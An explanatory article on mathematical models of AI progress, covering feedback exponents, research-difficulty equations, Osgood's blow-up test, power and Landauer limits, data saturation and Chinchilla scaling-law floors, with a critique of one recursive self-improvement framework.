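# Data saturation and compounding investment in models of AI progress: when resource limits bind

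## What models of AI progress contain, and where the scenarios come from

A model of AI progress is a set of equations relating how fast AI systems improve to the inputs used to develop them. Economists and AI researchers use these models to study how fast AI could advance, especially once AI systems do part of the research behind their successors. The answers vary widely, mostly because the models differ on which inputs matter and whether each can keep growing.

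In models of AI progress, the quantity that improves is capability (I), a single number for how well AI systems perform across a set of tasks. Compute (C) is the calculation available for training systems, running experiments and operating the finished product. Data (D) is the text, images and other records that systems learn from. Energy (E) runs and cools the chips, and capital (K) pays for nearly everything on this list. Algorithmic efficiency (A) represents the quality of the methods, and modellers define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a new method reaches the same result with half the compute, A doubles. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026,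 or roughly two and a half times a year.

The idea that AI might become one of the inputs is older than any of these measurements. Good (1965), a statistician, argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity too. He expected that once such a machine existed, machines would design all the later ones, and he thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

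He gave no equation for it, and the last step needs one. Cunningham and colleagues object that the explosion may never happen if ideas get harder to find, or if the loop runs short of something the machines cannot supply. If each generation of AI is 10 percent better at research but faces problems 20 percent harder, progress slows even with no humans involved.

### How strongly improvement feeds on itself

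Elasticity compares those two percentages. It is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one percent. A pizza that is 1 percent wider has about 2 percent more area, so the elasticity of area with respect to width is 2. A square garden with 1 percent more area needs about half a percent more fence, so the elasticity of fence length with respect to area is 0.5. When one quantity is a fixed power of another, the elasticity is the exponent. Doubling the pizza's width therefore multiplies its area by 2², or 4, and doubling the garden's area multiplies the fence it needs by 2^0.5, or about 1.41.

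The feedback exponent, p, is the elasticity of the rate of improvement with respect to capability, with resources held fixed. The simplest model of self-improvement has p and almost nothing else in it:

dI/dt = k·I^p

Here dI/dt is the gain in capability per year, and k is a constant that absorbs everything the model leaves out, the stock of chips and data included. To solve the equation, divide both sides by I^p and integrate from a starting level I₀:

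- for p = 1, I(t) = I₀·e^(k·t)
- for any other p, I(t) = [I₀^(1−p) + (1−p)·k·t]^(1/(1−p))

When p is above 1, the term (1−p)·k·t is negative, so the square bracket shrinks over time and reaches zero at t* = I₀^(1−p) / (k·(p−1)). Because the outer exponent is also negative, capability grows without limit as t approaches t*. All three cases in the table start at I = 1 with k = 0.1, so each initially grows at 10 percent a year.

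| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | no finite value |

Doubling times explain the last column. With p = 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years. With p = 0.5, the first takes 8.3 years and each later one takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. With p = 1.5, the first takes 5.9 years, the second 4.1 and the third 2.9, and the times shrink so quickly that any number of doublings takes less than 20 years in total. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a similar calculation that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff made in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years and AI systems do all the research behind later doublings. Because the systems now run twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the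 one after that takes half a year, and the whole infinite series adds up to four years. This is the p = 2 case of the equation above.

The early rows matter as much as the late ones. After five years, the highest and lowest columns differ by 14 percent, which is well within the expected disagreement between two ways of scoring an AI system.

When p is below 1, capability still grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. Bounded growth requires an extra term, as in the logistic equation dI/dt = k·I·(1 − I/I_max), whose solution follows an S-curve and levels off at I_max. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, while faster-than-exponential growth has a rising one. Finite-time blow-up, also called runaway growth or a singularity, is growth that exceeds every finite level before a fixed date. In the power-law equation, any faster-than-exponential growth ends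 in a blow-up. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of power laws, since dI/dt = k·I·log I gives an ever-rising percentage rate but a finite value at every date.

The usual claim is that a curve of this shape could fit a long stretch of progress better than an exponential would, until some factor outside the equation changes the trend. That factor would have to appear before t*, the date at which the curve reaches infinity. Ord, who works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally.

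The value of p depends on how capability is scored, whichever equation is used. Ord gives the example of chess ratings. The Elo scale is the logarithm of an underlying measure of playing strength, so the same progress is linear in Elo and exponential in strength. Replacing I with its logarithm turns an exponent of 1 into an exponent of 0. Blow-up survives this change, because if a quantity grows past every finite level, so does its logarithm. It may not survive a change to a score with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. A claim that p is above or below 1 therefore means little unless the scale is specified.

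### Research that gets harder

The constant k hides the researchers. Most current models bring them out with an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised for technology in general. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, was arguing against theories in which a larger research effort yields a permanently higher growth rate, a prediction that did not match the record of the industrialised economies. His equation, in the form now common in work on AI, is:

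dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Jones used A for the technology of a whole economy, and modellers of AI use it for algorithmic efficiency. L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, captures what economists call stepping on toes, where researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers produce 1.41 times the progress. The exponent β, which is above zero, captures fishing out, where people tend to find the easy ideas first. If β is 0.5, doubling A still raises the absolute rate of progress by a factor of 1.41, but the percentage growth rate falls to 71 percent of its earlier value. At β = 1, past discoveries do not affect the absolute rate, and above 1 they slow it down.

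With a fixed number of researchers, the feedback exponent of this equation is 1−β, which is always below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. Steady growth requires a growing workforce. The percentage growth rate of A is δ·L^λ·A^(−β), which stays constant while L grows at a rate n only if A grows at λ·n/β. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that λ/β is about 0.32 for the whole American economy. At that ratio, research effort that grows by 3 percent a year produces technological growth of about 1 percent a year. This is why Jones concludes that long-run growth depends on factors such as population growth.

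AI matters to this equation because it changes what L is. Nobody can order a million more trained scientists for next year, but a company that has an AI system able to do research can run more copies of it. In the terms that Erdil and Besiroglu use, labour becomes "accumulable": investment can enlarge it, as it enlarges the stock of machines. Suppose AI does all the research. The amount of labour is then the compute available multiplied by the efficiency with which the software uses it, L = C·A in suitable units, and the equation becomes:

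dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

A now enters twice, as the stock of past discoveries and as the size of the workforce. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the same loop, in which better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. A's second role raises the feedback exponent from 1−β to 1+λ−β, which exceeds 1 on a fixed stock of compute exactly when λ is larger than β. Cunningham and colleagues call this outcome self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that the growth rate of AI progress rises without any growth in outside inputs.

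At the economy-wide ratio of 0.32, the condition fails by a wide margin. Full automation of research would then bring a burst of progress followed by a slowdown, unless compute kept growing. AI software may have a different ratio, however, and other loops can also add to the exponent. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that improve one another and adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth in the model becomes explosive when the loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

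This literature can blur the difference between efficiency and ability. The equation describes A, how efficiently a given level of ability can be achieved, while Good was writing about ability itself, I. Ord suggests "labour explosion" as a more exact name for what the efficiency models describe. He treats them as roughly a lower bound, since AI systems doing research could also work on making their successors more intelligent, but moving from A to I still requires an extra assumption.

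### Limits that bind and limits with slack

These models treat resources as a constant or as a term that grows on its own. A bakery illustrates what happens when one resource runs short. Its oven can bake 100 loaves an hour, but its mixer can make dough for only 60, so the bakery sells 60 loaves an hour. A second oven would not raise output, because the first already has room for 40 more loaves an hour. A faster mixer would raise output until it reached 100 loaves an hour, when the oven would become the limit.

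A limit binds if loosening it would speed up progress. The oven's capacity is limited and known, but only the mixer's limit binds. Similarly, if a data centre has power for 100,000 chips but only 60,000 on site, its grid connection does not slow progress until enough chips arrive to use all that power.

A resource envelope is an upper bound on the rate of improvement, set by power, bandwidth, memory or other inputs. One common way to build it is to calculate the fastest rate each input would allow on its own and take the lowest. Under a constant bound, capability can still pass any level given enough time. Whether an envelope rules out a blow-up depends on how the bound rises with capability.

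Real inputs can usually replace each other more easily than an oven and a mixer can. A laboratory short of data can often make up part of the shortfall with more compute. Many models therefore multiply the inputs together, each raised to a power, so that more of any input always raises output at least a little. Cunningham and colleagues point out that whether an input becomes a bottleneck depends on how complementary it is to the others, meaning how poorly they substitute for it. Two modellers can agree on every measured quantity of chips, power and data and still disagree about whether data will stop progress, because one multiplies the inputs and the other takes the minimum.

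### The origin of the scenarios

The scenarios of saturating data and compounding investment come from a mathematical paper of November 2025 on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. The paper aims to replace speculation about runaway growth with conditions that engineers could check against measurements. Its abstract lists three worked cases: capped power, saturating data (where the supply of useful training data levels off), and investment that amplifies growth.

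The first version has a case study for only the last of these three scenarios, in which capital compounds, pays for compute and so drives capability. Its conclusion lists closed-form results for all three and calls the data case "logistic" (S-shaped), but the case-study chapter has no equation for the data supply and no calculation for a power cap.

The general equations are there, however, and they are enough to work with. Rewritten in the symbols used above, with a, b and c for the elasticities of the three resources, the central one is:

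dI/dt = k·I^p·C^a·D^b·E^c

Capital K grows according to dK/dt = r·K^ζ, less depreciation, where r sets the pace of reinvestment and ζ is the capital exponent. The worked example sets ζ above 1, so capital follows the same mathematics as the last column of the table and grows to infinity in finite time by itself.

The missing cases follow by substitution. If data saturates, D rises along an S-curve to a ceiling D_max and the other terms stay the same. If power is capped, E stops at a fixed level, which limits how far compute can grow. The derivations for data and power below start from these equations, but their results do not appear in the paper.

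## How a resource limit can rule out runaway growth

A data centre with a fixed grid connection can do only a limited amount of calculation per second. Capability could still grow to infinity in a finite time, because the same amount of calculation may bring larger and larger gains as the systems that direct it improve. A resource limit rules out such growth only if this feedback is weak enough, and an exact test determines how weak it has to be.

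Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, the paper in which the two scenarios first appeared, write a resource limit as an inequality:

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I)·φ(t)

The right-hand side is the resource envelope. The hardware sets φ(t), which can change from year to year as an operator adds power or chips. The function Φ(I) describes how capability speeds its own improvement. If Φ(I) = I, a system that is twice as capable can improve up to twice as fast on the same hardware. If Φ is a constant, greater capability does not raise the maximum rate of improvement.

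Ord points out that a growth curve with a maximum slope tends towards a straight line, while one with a maximum percentage growth rate tends towards an exponential. With φ held constant, a constant Φ gives the straight line and Φ(I) = I gives the exponential.

### How the hardware sets φ

Jafari and colleagues calculate three rates, one each for power, input-output bandwidth and memory bandwidth, and take the smallest.

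The power available for calculation is the power a site draws from the grid minus the losses. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts, and its transformers and rectifiers pass on 95 percent of that. The cooling system removes four units of heat for every unit of electricity it uses, so it takes a fifth of the remaining power and leaves 76 megawatts for the chips. If 80 percent of that goes into useful switching and the rest is lost as leakage, the site has about 61 megawatts for calculation.

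Present-day chips constantly overwrite stored values, and erasing each old bit uses some energy. Dividing the 61 megawatts by the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit gives the largest possible number of erasures per second. The last step is to multiply this number by σ, the largest gain in capability that one erased bit can bring.

Of the other two rates, one is σ times the number of bits per second that the site can move in and out, and the other is σ times the number of bits per second that can pass between the processors and their memory. Taking the minimum of the three rates means that the smallest sets the limit, as with the bakery's oven and mixer.

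### Why the envelope can exclude a blow-up

Ord derives the condition for runaway growth from the time each small gain in capability takes. If φ is 1, capability at level I rises at a rate of at most Φ(I), so a small gain dI takes at least dI/Φ(I). Adding up these times gives the minimum total time for the whole increase.

With Φ(I) = I, every doubling takes 0.69 years, so infinitely many doublings take forever. With Φ(I) = I², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example, and growth from 1 to infinity takes one year.

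The general proof compares this requirement with what the hardware supplies. It assumes that φ has a finite integral over every finite period and that the integral of 1/Φ from the starting level to infinity is infinite.

1. Divide the envelope inequality by Φ(I), which is positive. This gives (dI/dt)/Φ(I) ≤ φ(t).
2. Integrate both sides from the start to time t. The left side becomes the integral of 1/Φ from I₀ to I(t), which is the cost of the climb so far. The right side becomes the running total of φ.
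3. Suppose that capability blows up at some finite date T. As t approaches T, I(t) goes to infinity, and so the cost on the left also goes to infinity.
4. The running total of φ up to T is finite. An infinite cost cannot be less than or equal to a finite total, so no such date exists.

The divergence of the integral of 1/Φ is called the Osgood condition, after William Osgood, who published the test in 1898. It is still the standard criterion. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (2026) describes it as the well-known necessary and sufficient test for an equation in which the rate depends only on the current level.

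When Φ(I) = I^p and capability starts at 1, reaching infinite capability takes 1/(p−1) units of the resource if p is above 1, and no finite amount is enough otherwise. The function I·log I from the previous section also satisfies the Osgood condition, as does I·log I·log(log I), but Ord shows that raising the last factor in either function to any power above 1 makes it fail the condition.

The proof needs both assumptions. For example, Φ(I) = I satisfies the Osgood condition, but if φ(t) = 1/(1−t), with t in years, capability that starts at 1 follows I = 1/(1−t) and reaches infinity after one year. A φ like this requires an input that becomes infinite, as capital does when ζ is above 1.

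No single site could have such a φ, because a finite grid connection supplies only a finite amount of energy in any finite period. Jafari and colleagues also cite limits on how much information a region of given size and energy can store and how fast it can process that information. These also cap φ in the model. Each of these limits guarantees the assumption about φ but has no bearing on Φ.

### A worked case with capped power

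Suppose a power cap holds φ at 0.5 a year, capability I starts at 1, and improvement is as fast as the envelope allows. If Φ(I) = I^p, then dI/dt = 0.5·I^p. Capability is e^(0.5·t) when p = 1, but when p = 1.2 it is (1 − 0.1·t)^(−5), which grows without bound as t approaches 10 years.

| Year | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.49 | 2.72 | 3.05 |
| 5 | 7.59 | 12.2 | 32 |
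| 8 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 9 | 24.8 | 90.0 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | no finite value |

The site never draws more power in the last column than in the other two. At p = 1.2, the time to reach infinity is 1/0.2, or 5, divided by φ, which gives ten years when φ is 0.5 a year. Doubling the cap shortens the time to this blow-up to 5 years, and halving it lengthens the time to 20. The cap therefore affects when the blow-up happens, but whether it happens at all depends only on p. The date is also very sensitive to p near the threshold. At the original cap, the blow-up is 40 years away for p = 1.05 and 200 years away for p = 1.01.

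A resource limit that keeps tightening can rule out runaway growth in cases where a fixed limit cannot. In *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations*, Ceballos-Lira, Macías-Díaz and Villa (2010) studied how cracks spread in structures such as aircraft wings, where longer cracks grow faster. They proved that when y grows at exactly the rate a(t)·b(y), it blows up in finite time if and only if the integral of 1/b from y's starting value to infinity is smaller than the integral of a over all future time.

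For p = 1.2, capability blows up only if φ adds up to more than 5 over the whole future. If φ starts at 0.5 and declines continuously at 5 percent a year, its total is 10, and the decline only delays the blow-up from year 10 to year 13.9. If it declines at 20 percent a year, the total is only 2.5 and capability levels off at 32. So if Φ fails the Osgood condition, a blow-up is possible even with a finite φ, but not certain.

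Jafari and colleagues also have a theorem for the opposite purpose, to show when a blow-up must happen and by what date. It assumes that dI/dt is at least a₀·I^p, with p above 1, whenever capability is at or above some threshold I₁. For a system that starts below the threshold, their latest possible date is

(I₁^(1−p) − I₀^(1−p)) / (a₀·(p−1))

This value is always negative. The exponent 1−p is below zero, so raising the larger number, I₁, to it gives the smaller result. With a₀ = 0.5, p = 1.2, a starting value of 1 and a threshold of 32, the formula gives a blow-up time at least five years before the start.

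Reversing the sign would not repair it, because the theorem assumes nothing about growth below the threshold. A system that stays at 1 forever meets the theorem's conditions and never blows up. The conditions do imply that if capability reaches I₁, it blows up within I₁^(1−p)/(a₀·(p−1)) of that date, which is another five years in this example. The bound for a system that starts at or above the threshold is correct, and the proof that an envelope can exclude a blow-up does not use this theorem.

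### The total feedback exponent

So far p has been a given number. It has several parts, because capability can speed up improvement directly, through better algorithms, or by bringing in more resources. Jafari and colleagues add these up in a total exponent:

p_tot = q + γξ + α·v_C + β·v_D + α̃·v_E

The exponents α, β and α̃ are the a, b and c of the general equation in the previous section. This β is unrelated to the β that represents fishing out in Jones's equation. Each v is the elasticity of a resource with respect to capability. The values in the table are invented for illustration.

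| Term | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | direct effect of capability on the rate of improvement | 0.6 |
| γξ | effect through algorithms: ξ is the percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency for each percent of capability, and γ is the effect of that efficiency on the rate | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |
| α·v_C | effect through compute: more capable AI attracts or produces more compute (v_C), which speeds improvement (α) | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
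| β·v_D | the same for data | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| α̃·v_E | the same for energy | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| p_tot | total | 1.14 |

With a total of 1.14, this system would have runaway growth if nothing intervened. If the site reaches its power cap, energy and compute can no longer grow in response to gains in capability, so both elasticities fall to zero and the total drops to 0.89. If data also stops growing, the total is 0.8, which is q + γξ. This is the feedback exponent p, which is defined with resources held fixed, so no resource cap can lower it further.

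Diminishing returns can lower the total in the table. Each additional unit of effort by developers typically reduces a model's error rate by less, and Jafari and colleagues allow for this by shrinking α, β, γ and α̃ by a common factor. If that factor is one half, the total falls from 1.14 to 0.87 without any cap.

Their definition of v is inconsistent. When they introduce the sum, v is the percentage change in a resource for each percent increase in capability, but in their chapter on investment it is the percentage change for each percent increase in capital. Only the elasticity with respect to capability belongs in the sum, unless capital and capability grow in proportion. If compute rises by half a percent for each percent increase in capital, and capital rises by 2 percent for each percent increase in capability, then the correct v_C is 1 and the compute term is 0.4 instead of 0.2. In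 the table's example, this correction alone would raise the total to 1.34.

A total above 1 does not guarantee a blow-up either. The elasticity of I·log I is 1 + 1/log I, which is above 1 whenever log I is positive. It is still 1.1 when I reaches 22,000, yet growth at this rate never blows up. To guarantee a blow-up, the exponent has to stay above 1 by a fixed margin, for example by never falling below 1.01. Jafari and colleagues include this margin in their formal result but omit it from their rule of thumb that p_tot above 1 means danger. Their abstract gives a different condition, α + γ > 1, which matches the sum only when q is 0, algorithmic efficiency and compute both grow in proportion to capability, and data and energy do not respond to capability.

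### How far away the Landauer limit is

The least energy for erasing a bit comes from Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. Erasing one bit at absolute temperature T releases at least k_B·T·ln 2 of heat, where k_B is the Boltzmann constant, 1.38×10^−23 joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, a little above room temperature, this is 2.87×10^−21 joules. One gigawatt is a billion joules per second, so a gigawatt of usable power allows at most

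10^9 / (2.87×10^−21) ≈ 3.5×10^29 bit erasures per second.

Current hardware running on one gigawatt falls short of the Landauer figure by a factor of 30 million. According to NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8* specifications, a system with eight Rubin chips draws about 24 kilowatts and performs up to 2.8×10^17 training operations per second on 4-bit numbers. One gigawatt would run about 42,000 of these systems, for a total of 1.2×10^22 operations per second.

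The comparison understates the chips' efficiency, since one arithmetic operation erases many bits. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, warns that the two units are not directly comparable for this reason. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that a highly efficient chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. If every switch counts as one erasure, the gap shrinks to a factor of between ten thousand and a million. This is consistent with the estimate in *Photons = Tokens* (2026) that a switch in a modern chip uses a thousand to a million times the Landauer minimum. Actual workloads also fall short of the advertised peak. Sharma assumes 10^12 operations per joule for AI hardware in 2026, about a twelfth of the Rubin system's peak training rate.

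Conventional chips will probably stop improving long before they reach the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues estimated where this will happen for CMOS, the technology used in nearly all current processors. They started with the energy per switch, which must be roughly 10 to 350 times the minimum because a transistor working at the minimum would make constant errors. They then added the energy needed to charge the tiny wires that connect the transistors. These wires probably already use more power than the transistors do.

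Their central estimate for the best possible chip is 4.7×10^15 4-bit operations per joule, uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction. That is 400 times the peak training rate of the Rubin system. The estimate does not apply to reversible logic, which would recover most of the energy in each switch instead of releasing it as heat. Computation that erases no information would also not be subject to the Landauer limit.

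The ceiling is just as far off for the planet as a whole. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, combines the CMOS estimate with the assumption that computing could use at most 1 percent of the energy the Earth radiates. This gives a limit of 2×10^38 operations per year, which would take half a billion gigawatt sites full of Rubin systems running at peak speed. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats Landauer-scale limits as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

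The Landauer limit does not meet the definition of a binding limit, because no data centre would run faster if physics allowed ten times as many erasures per joule. Power can still bind through the energy that actual chips use per operation and how quickly operators can obtain electricity and chips. An envelope based on these measured quantities would be at least several thousand times tighter than the Landauer envelope.

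The Rubin specifications also show a problem with taking the minimum of the three rates. By Landauer's formula, 24 kilowatts allows 8.4×10^24 erasures per second. The system's memory moves 1.3×10^15 bits per second, and the links between its chips, its closest equivalent to input-output bandwidth, move 2.3×10^14. Jafari and colleagues multiply all three numbers by the same σ, so the links set the limit, at a rate 36 billion times lower than the one power allows.

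That result is an artefact of the units. The system can perform about 1,200 operations for each bit sent over a link, and each operation erases many bits, so one bit sent corresponds to far more calculation than one bit erased. Each of the three rates needs its own σ before we can tell from the minimum which resource is scarce.

### Whether the gain per erased bit has a fixed maximum

The argument from power also depends on σ being constant. Physics limits the number of erasures per second, and σ converts this into a limit on improvement. If the gain from each erased bit can keep rising, the limit on erasures does not cap φ.

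Jafari and colleagues write the rate of improvement as Φ(I)·Z, where Z stands for effective effort:

Z = C^α·D^β·E^α̃·A^γ

Algorithmic efficiency, A, is a factor in Z. Their power argument caps all of Z, so better algorithms cannot raise effort above a level set by the electricity supply, and only q matters for the Osgood condition. In their case-study chapter, they instead move A^γ out of Z and into Φ, which becomes I^(q+γξ). This leaves only compute, data and energy in Z, the part that resources could cap.

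Whether the cap covers algorithmic gains can decide whether growth runs away, even with the same building and grid connection. Suppose q is 0.8, γξ is 0.4 and φ is again 0.5 a year. If σ has a fixed maximum, the cap covers algorithmic gains, and capability follows the p = 0.8 column of the capped-power table, reaching 32 after ten years. If the cap doesn't cover them, capability follows the p = 1.2 column and goes to infinity in year 10.

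Past progress is evidence against treating σ as a constant that can be measured from present systems. Algorithmic efficiency has risen 700-fold since 2019, so each operation now contributes far more towards matching GPT-2. In theory, if AI does all the research, efficiency can also diverge while the number of operations per second stays constant. That model violates no law of thermodynamics, but it is incompatible with a fixed σ.

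One can defend the assumption by taking σ to be the best that any algorithm could ever achieve, rather than what present algorithms achieve. Any given capability must require some minimum amount of computation, and present methods may use far more than that. Ord lists such ceilings among the things that might end an intelligence explosion, and he distinguishes the limits of a hardware paradigm from those of an algorithmic one. He suggests that even the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best intelligence that the same compute could support.

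Even if each level requires some minimum amount of computation, σ need not be the same at every level. The step from one level to the next could require less computation as capability rises, depending partly on the scale used to measure capability. If the maximum gain per bit rises as I^s, the exponent in the envelope is q + s, and the Osgood condition requires q + s to be at most 1. Jafari and colleagues give neither a value for σ nor an argument that s is zero.

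A ceiling on algorithmic efficiency would again rule out runaway growth, but this would matter much less in practice. In the last example, γ = 1 and ξ = 0.4, so A = I^0.4. Suppose algorithms can become at most 100 times as efficient as they are at the start. Capability then follows the p = 1.2 column until year 9, when A reaches 100 and capability reaches 100,000. After that only q is left, so growth is slower than exponential and never blows up. Even so, capability in year 10 is 3.2 million, compared with 32 when σ was fixed from the start.

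## What the models predict when data stops growing

A supply of training data can stop growing without running out, because a laboratory that has collected all the useful text it can find can still train every later system on it. The effect on AI progress depends on where data enters the equations. A fixed supply keeps contributing to progress indefinitely if data sets the speed of improvement, but it eventually stops adding to progress if data sets how much a system can learn in total.

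The logistic equation from the first section is the simplest description of a supply that levels off:

dD/dt = g·D·(1 − D/D_max)

Here D_max is the ceiling, and g is the growth rate while the supply is still far below it.

### Data as a multiplier

Jafari and colleagues multiply the resources together. With energy left out, and with α and β as the exponents of compute and data, their equation is:

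dI/dt = k·I^p·C^α·D^β

Hold C fixed, divide by I^p and integrate. The right-hand side becomes a running total, S(t), which is k·C^α times the integral of D^β. Once data is close to its ceiling, S grows by the same amount every year, k·C^α·D_max^β. The solutions are those of the power-law equation in the first section, with S(t) in place of k·t:

- For p below 1, capability eventually rises as t^(1/(1−p)).
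- For p = 1, growth becomes exponential, at the rate k·C^α·D_max^β.
- For p above 1, capability blows up when S(t) reaches I₀^(1−p)/(p−1). S has no upper limit, so it always gets there.

Capability doesn't level off in any of these cases. As with the power cap, the limit on the resource leaves p alone.

For example, suppose p = 1.2, k·C^α = 0.5 a year and I₀ = 1, with units chosen so that the data factor D^β starts at 1 and levels off at 2. As in the capped-power example, the blow-up would take ten years at the starting rate and five at twice that rate, so it comes between year 5 and year 10 whatever path the data takes. The exact date depends on that path. If β is 0.5, the data ceiling is four times today's supply and g is 0.5 a year, the blow-up comes after 6.5 years.

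| Year | Data factor | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 2.91 | 3.29 | 3.90 |
| 4 | 1.69 | 8.85 | 15.4 | 52.2 |
| 6 | 1.87 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 122,000 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 138 | 4,440 | no finite value |
| 20 | 2.00 | 2,230 | 96 million | no finite value |

If data had kept growing at rate g without a ceiling, the blow-up would have come in year 5.0, so saturation delays it by a year and a half. At p = 1, the ceiling sets the long-run growth rate, which here is 100 percent a year, compounded continuously. At p = 0.8, capability eventually grows as the fifth power of time, and doubling the ceiling would make capability 5.7 times larger in the long run.

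The multiplier form also lets compute replace data without limit. With the illustrative exponents of the previous section, 0.4 for compute and 0.3 for data, a laboratory could make up for losing half its data with 1.7 times the compute, and for losing 99.9 percent of its data with 178 times the compute. The second result is hard to believe, which is a reason to distrust the form when data is very scarce relative to compute.

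### When compute cannot replace data

At the opposite extreme, data and compute are strict complements, like the bakery's oven and mixer. In suitable units, effort is then the smaller of C^α and D^β:

dI/dt = k·I^p·min(C^α, D^β)

If k is 0.5 and compute is always plentiful, data limits progress, and capability follows exactly the columns of the table above, including the blow-up in year 6.5. Buying enough chips to double C^α would bring the blow-up forward to year 3.7 in the multiplier form, but would change nothing under strict complements. Data therefore caps effort here, which caps the rate of improvement at any given level of capability, but a p above 1 still produces a blow-up.

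The result is different if the minimum describes the level of capability instead of its rate of change. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) sets the quality of a language model equal to the smaller of a·N^x and b·D^y, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). If D is fixed, quality cannot exceed b·D^y, however large the model is.

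Hao and Merrill use this to work out how much a monopoly would spend on training. When data is the limit, the most profitable model size depends on the data and the algorithms but not on the price of compute, so cheaper hardware lowers the training bill. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, which they conclude would be more than is profitable if data were the limit. Either data did not strictly limit those training runs or the companies were not maximising profit in the way the model assumes, but we can't tell which from the growth figures alone.

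### The bound from learning theory

Jafari and colleagues also try to limit the data exponent itself, using learning theory, the branch of statistics that studies how much a learner can infer from a given number of examples. For many classes of problem, no method can guarantee an excess error (the error above the lowest achievable level) below c·n^(−r) after n examples. The exponent r lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for harder problems.

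They conclude from this that the effective data exponent is at most β − r, multiplied by their common factor for diminishing returns. Leaving that factor aside, β = 0.3 and r = 0.1 give a limit of 0.2. With r = 0.5, the limit would be −0.2, which would mean more data slows progress. They later restate the limit with negative values replaced by zero.

The derivation fails because a lower limit on error does not restrict how fast the error falls. For example, an error that falls as n^(−0.2) always stays above n^(−0.5), so it respects a bound with r = 0.5. But its slope, 0.2·n^(−1.2), eventually exceeds the derived limit, which is a fixed multiple of n^(−1.5), however large that multiple is. The result also goes in the wrong direction, because harder problems have a smaller r, which loosens the limit on the exponent.

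Even a valid bound of this kind would not prevent runaway growth. If β were zero in the worked example, the data factor would stay at 1 and the blow-up would move to year 10.

One intermediate step, more revealing than the bound, makes the gain in capability from data proportional to dD/dt, the growth of the data supply. The gain would then stop when the supply stops growing, whereas in the multiplier equation a constant D keeps contributing every year. Learning theory does support a floor on the level of error, since with D examples no method can guarantee an excess error below c·D^(−r). Experiments on language models also point to a floor.

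### The floor in the scaling law

These experiments measure loss, which reflects how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. A loss of 3 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 5 percent, and a loss of 2 means about 14 percent.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute. Jafari and colleagues cite this work for their multiplier equation, but that equation describes how fast capability rises rather than the loss a model reaches. Kaplan and colleagues also noted that their compute trend, extended far enough, predicts a lower loss than their data trend allows. They expected their predictions to break down before that point.

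The best-known later version is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 to more than 400 training runs. With L now standing for loss, it is:

L = L∞ + a/N^x + b/D^y

L∞ is the loss that remains even with unlimited data and an infinitely large model, because text is partly unpredictable. If the amount of data D is fixed and the model size N grows without limit, the term that depends on N shrinks to zero and the loss approaches L∞ + b/D^y, which more compute cannot reduce.

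The height of this floor depends on whose constants one uses. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart, repeated the fit, and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early.

| | Published fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| b | 410.7 | 2,085 |
| y | 0.285 | 0.366 |
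| Floor with 1 trillion tokens | 1.850 | 1.902 |
| Floor with 10 trillion tokens | 1.775 | 1.854 |
| Floor with 100 trillion tokens | 1.736 | 1.833 |

With the corrected constants and 10 trillion tokens, a model with a trillion parameters has a loss of 1.886, and one with ten trillion has 1.868. The larger model takes about ten times the compute to train. Each further tenfold increase in parameters divides the remaining distance to the floor by 2.2.

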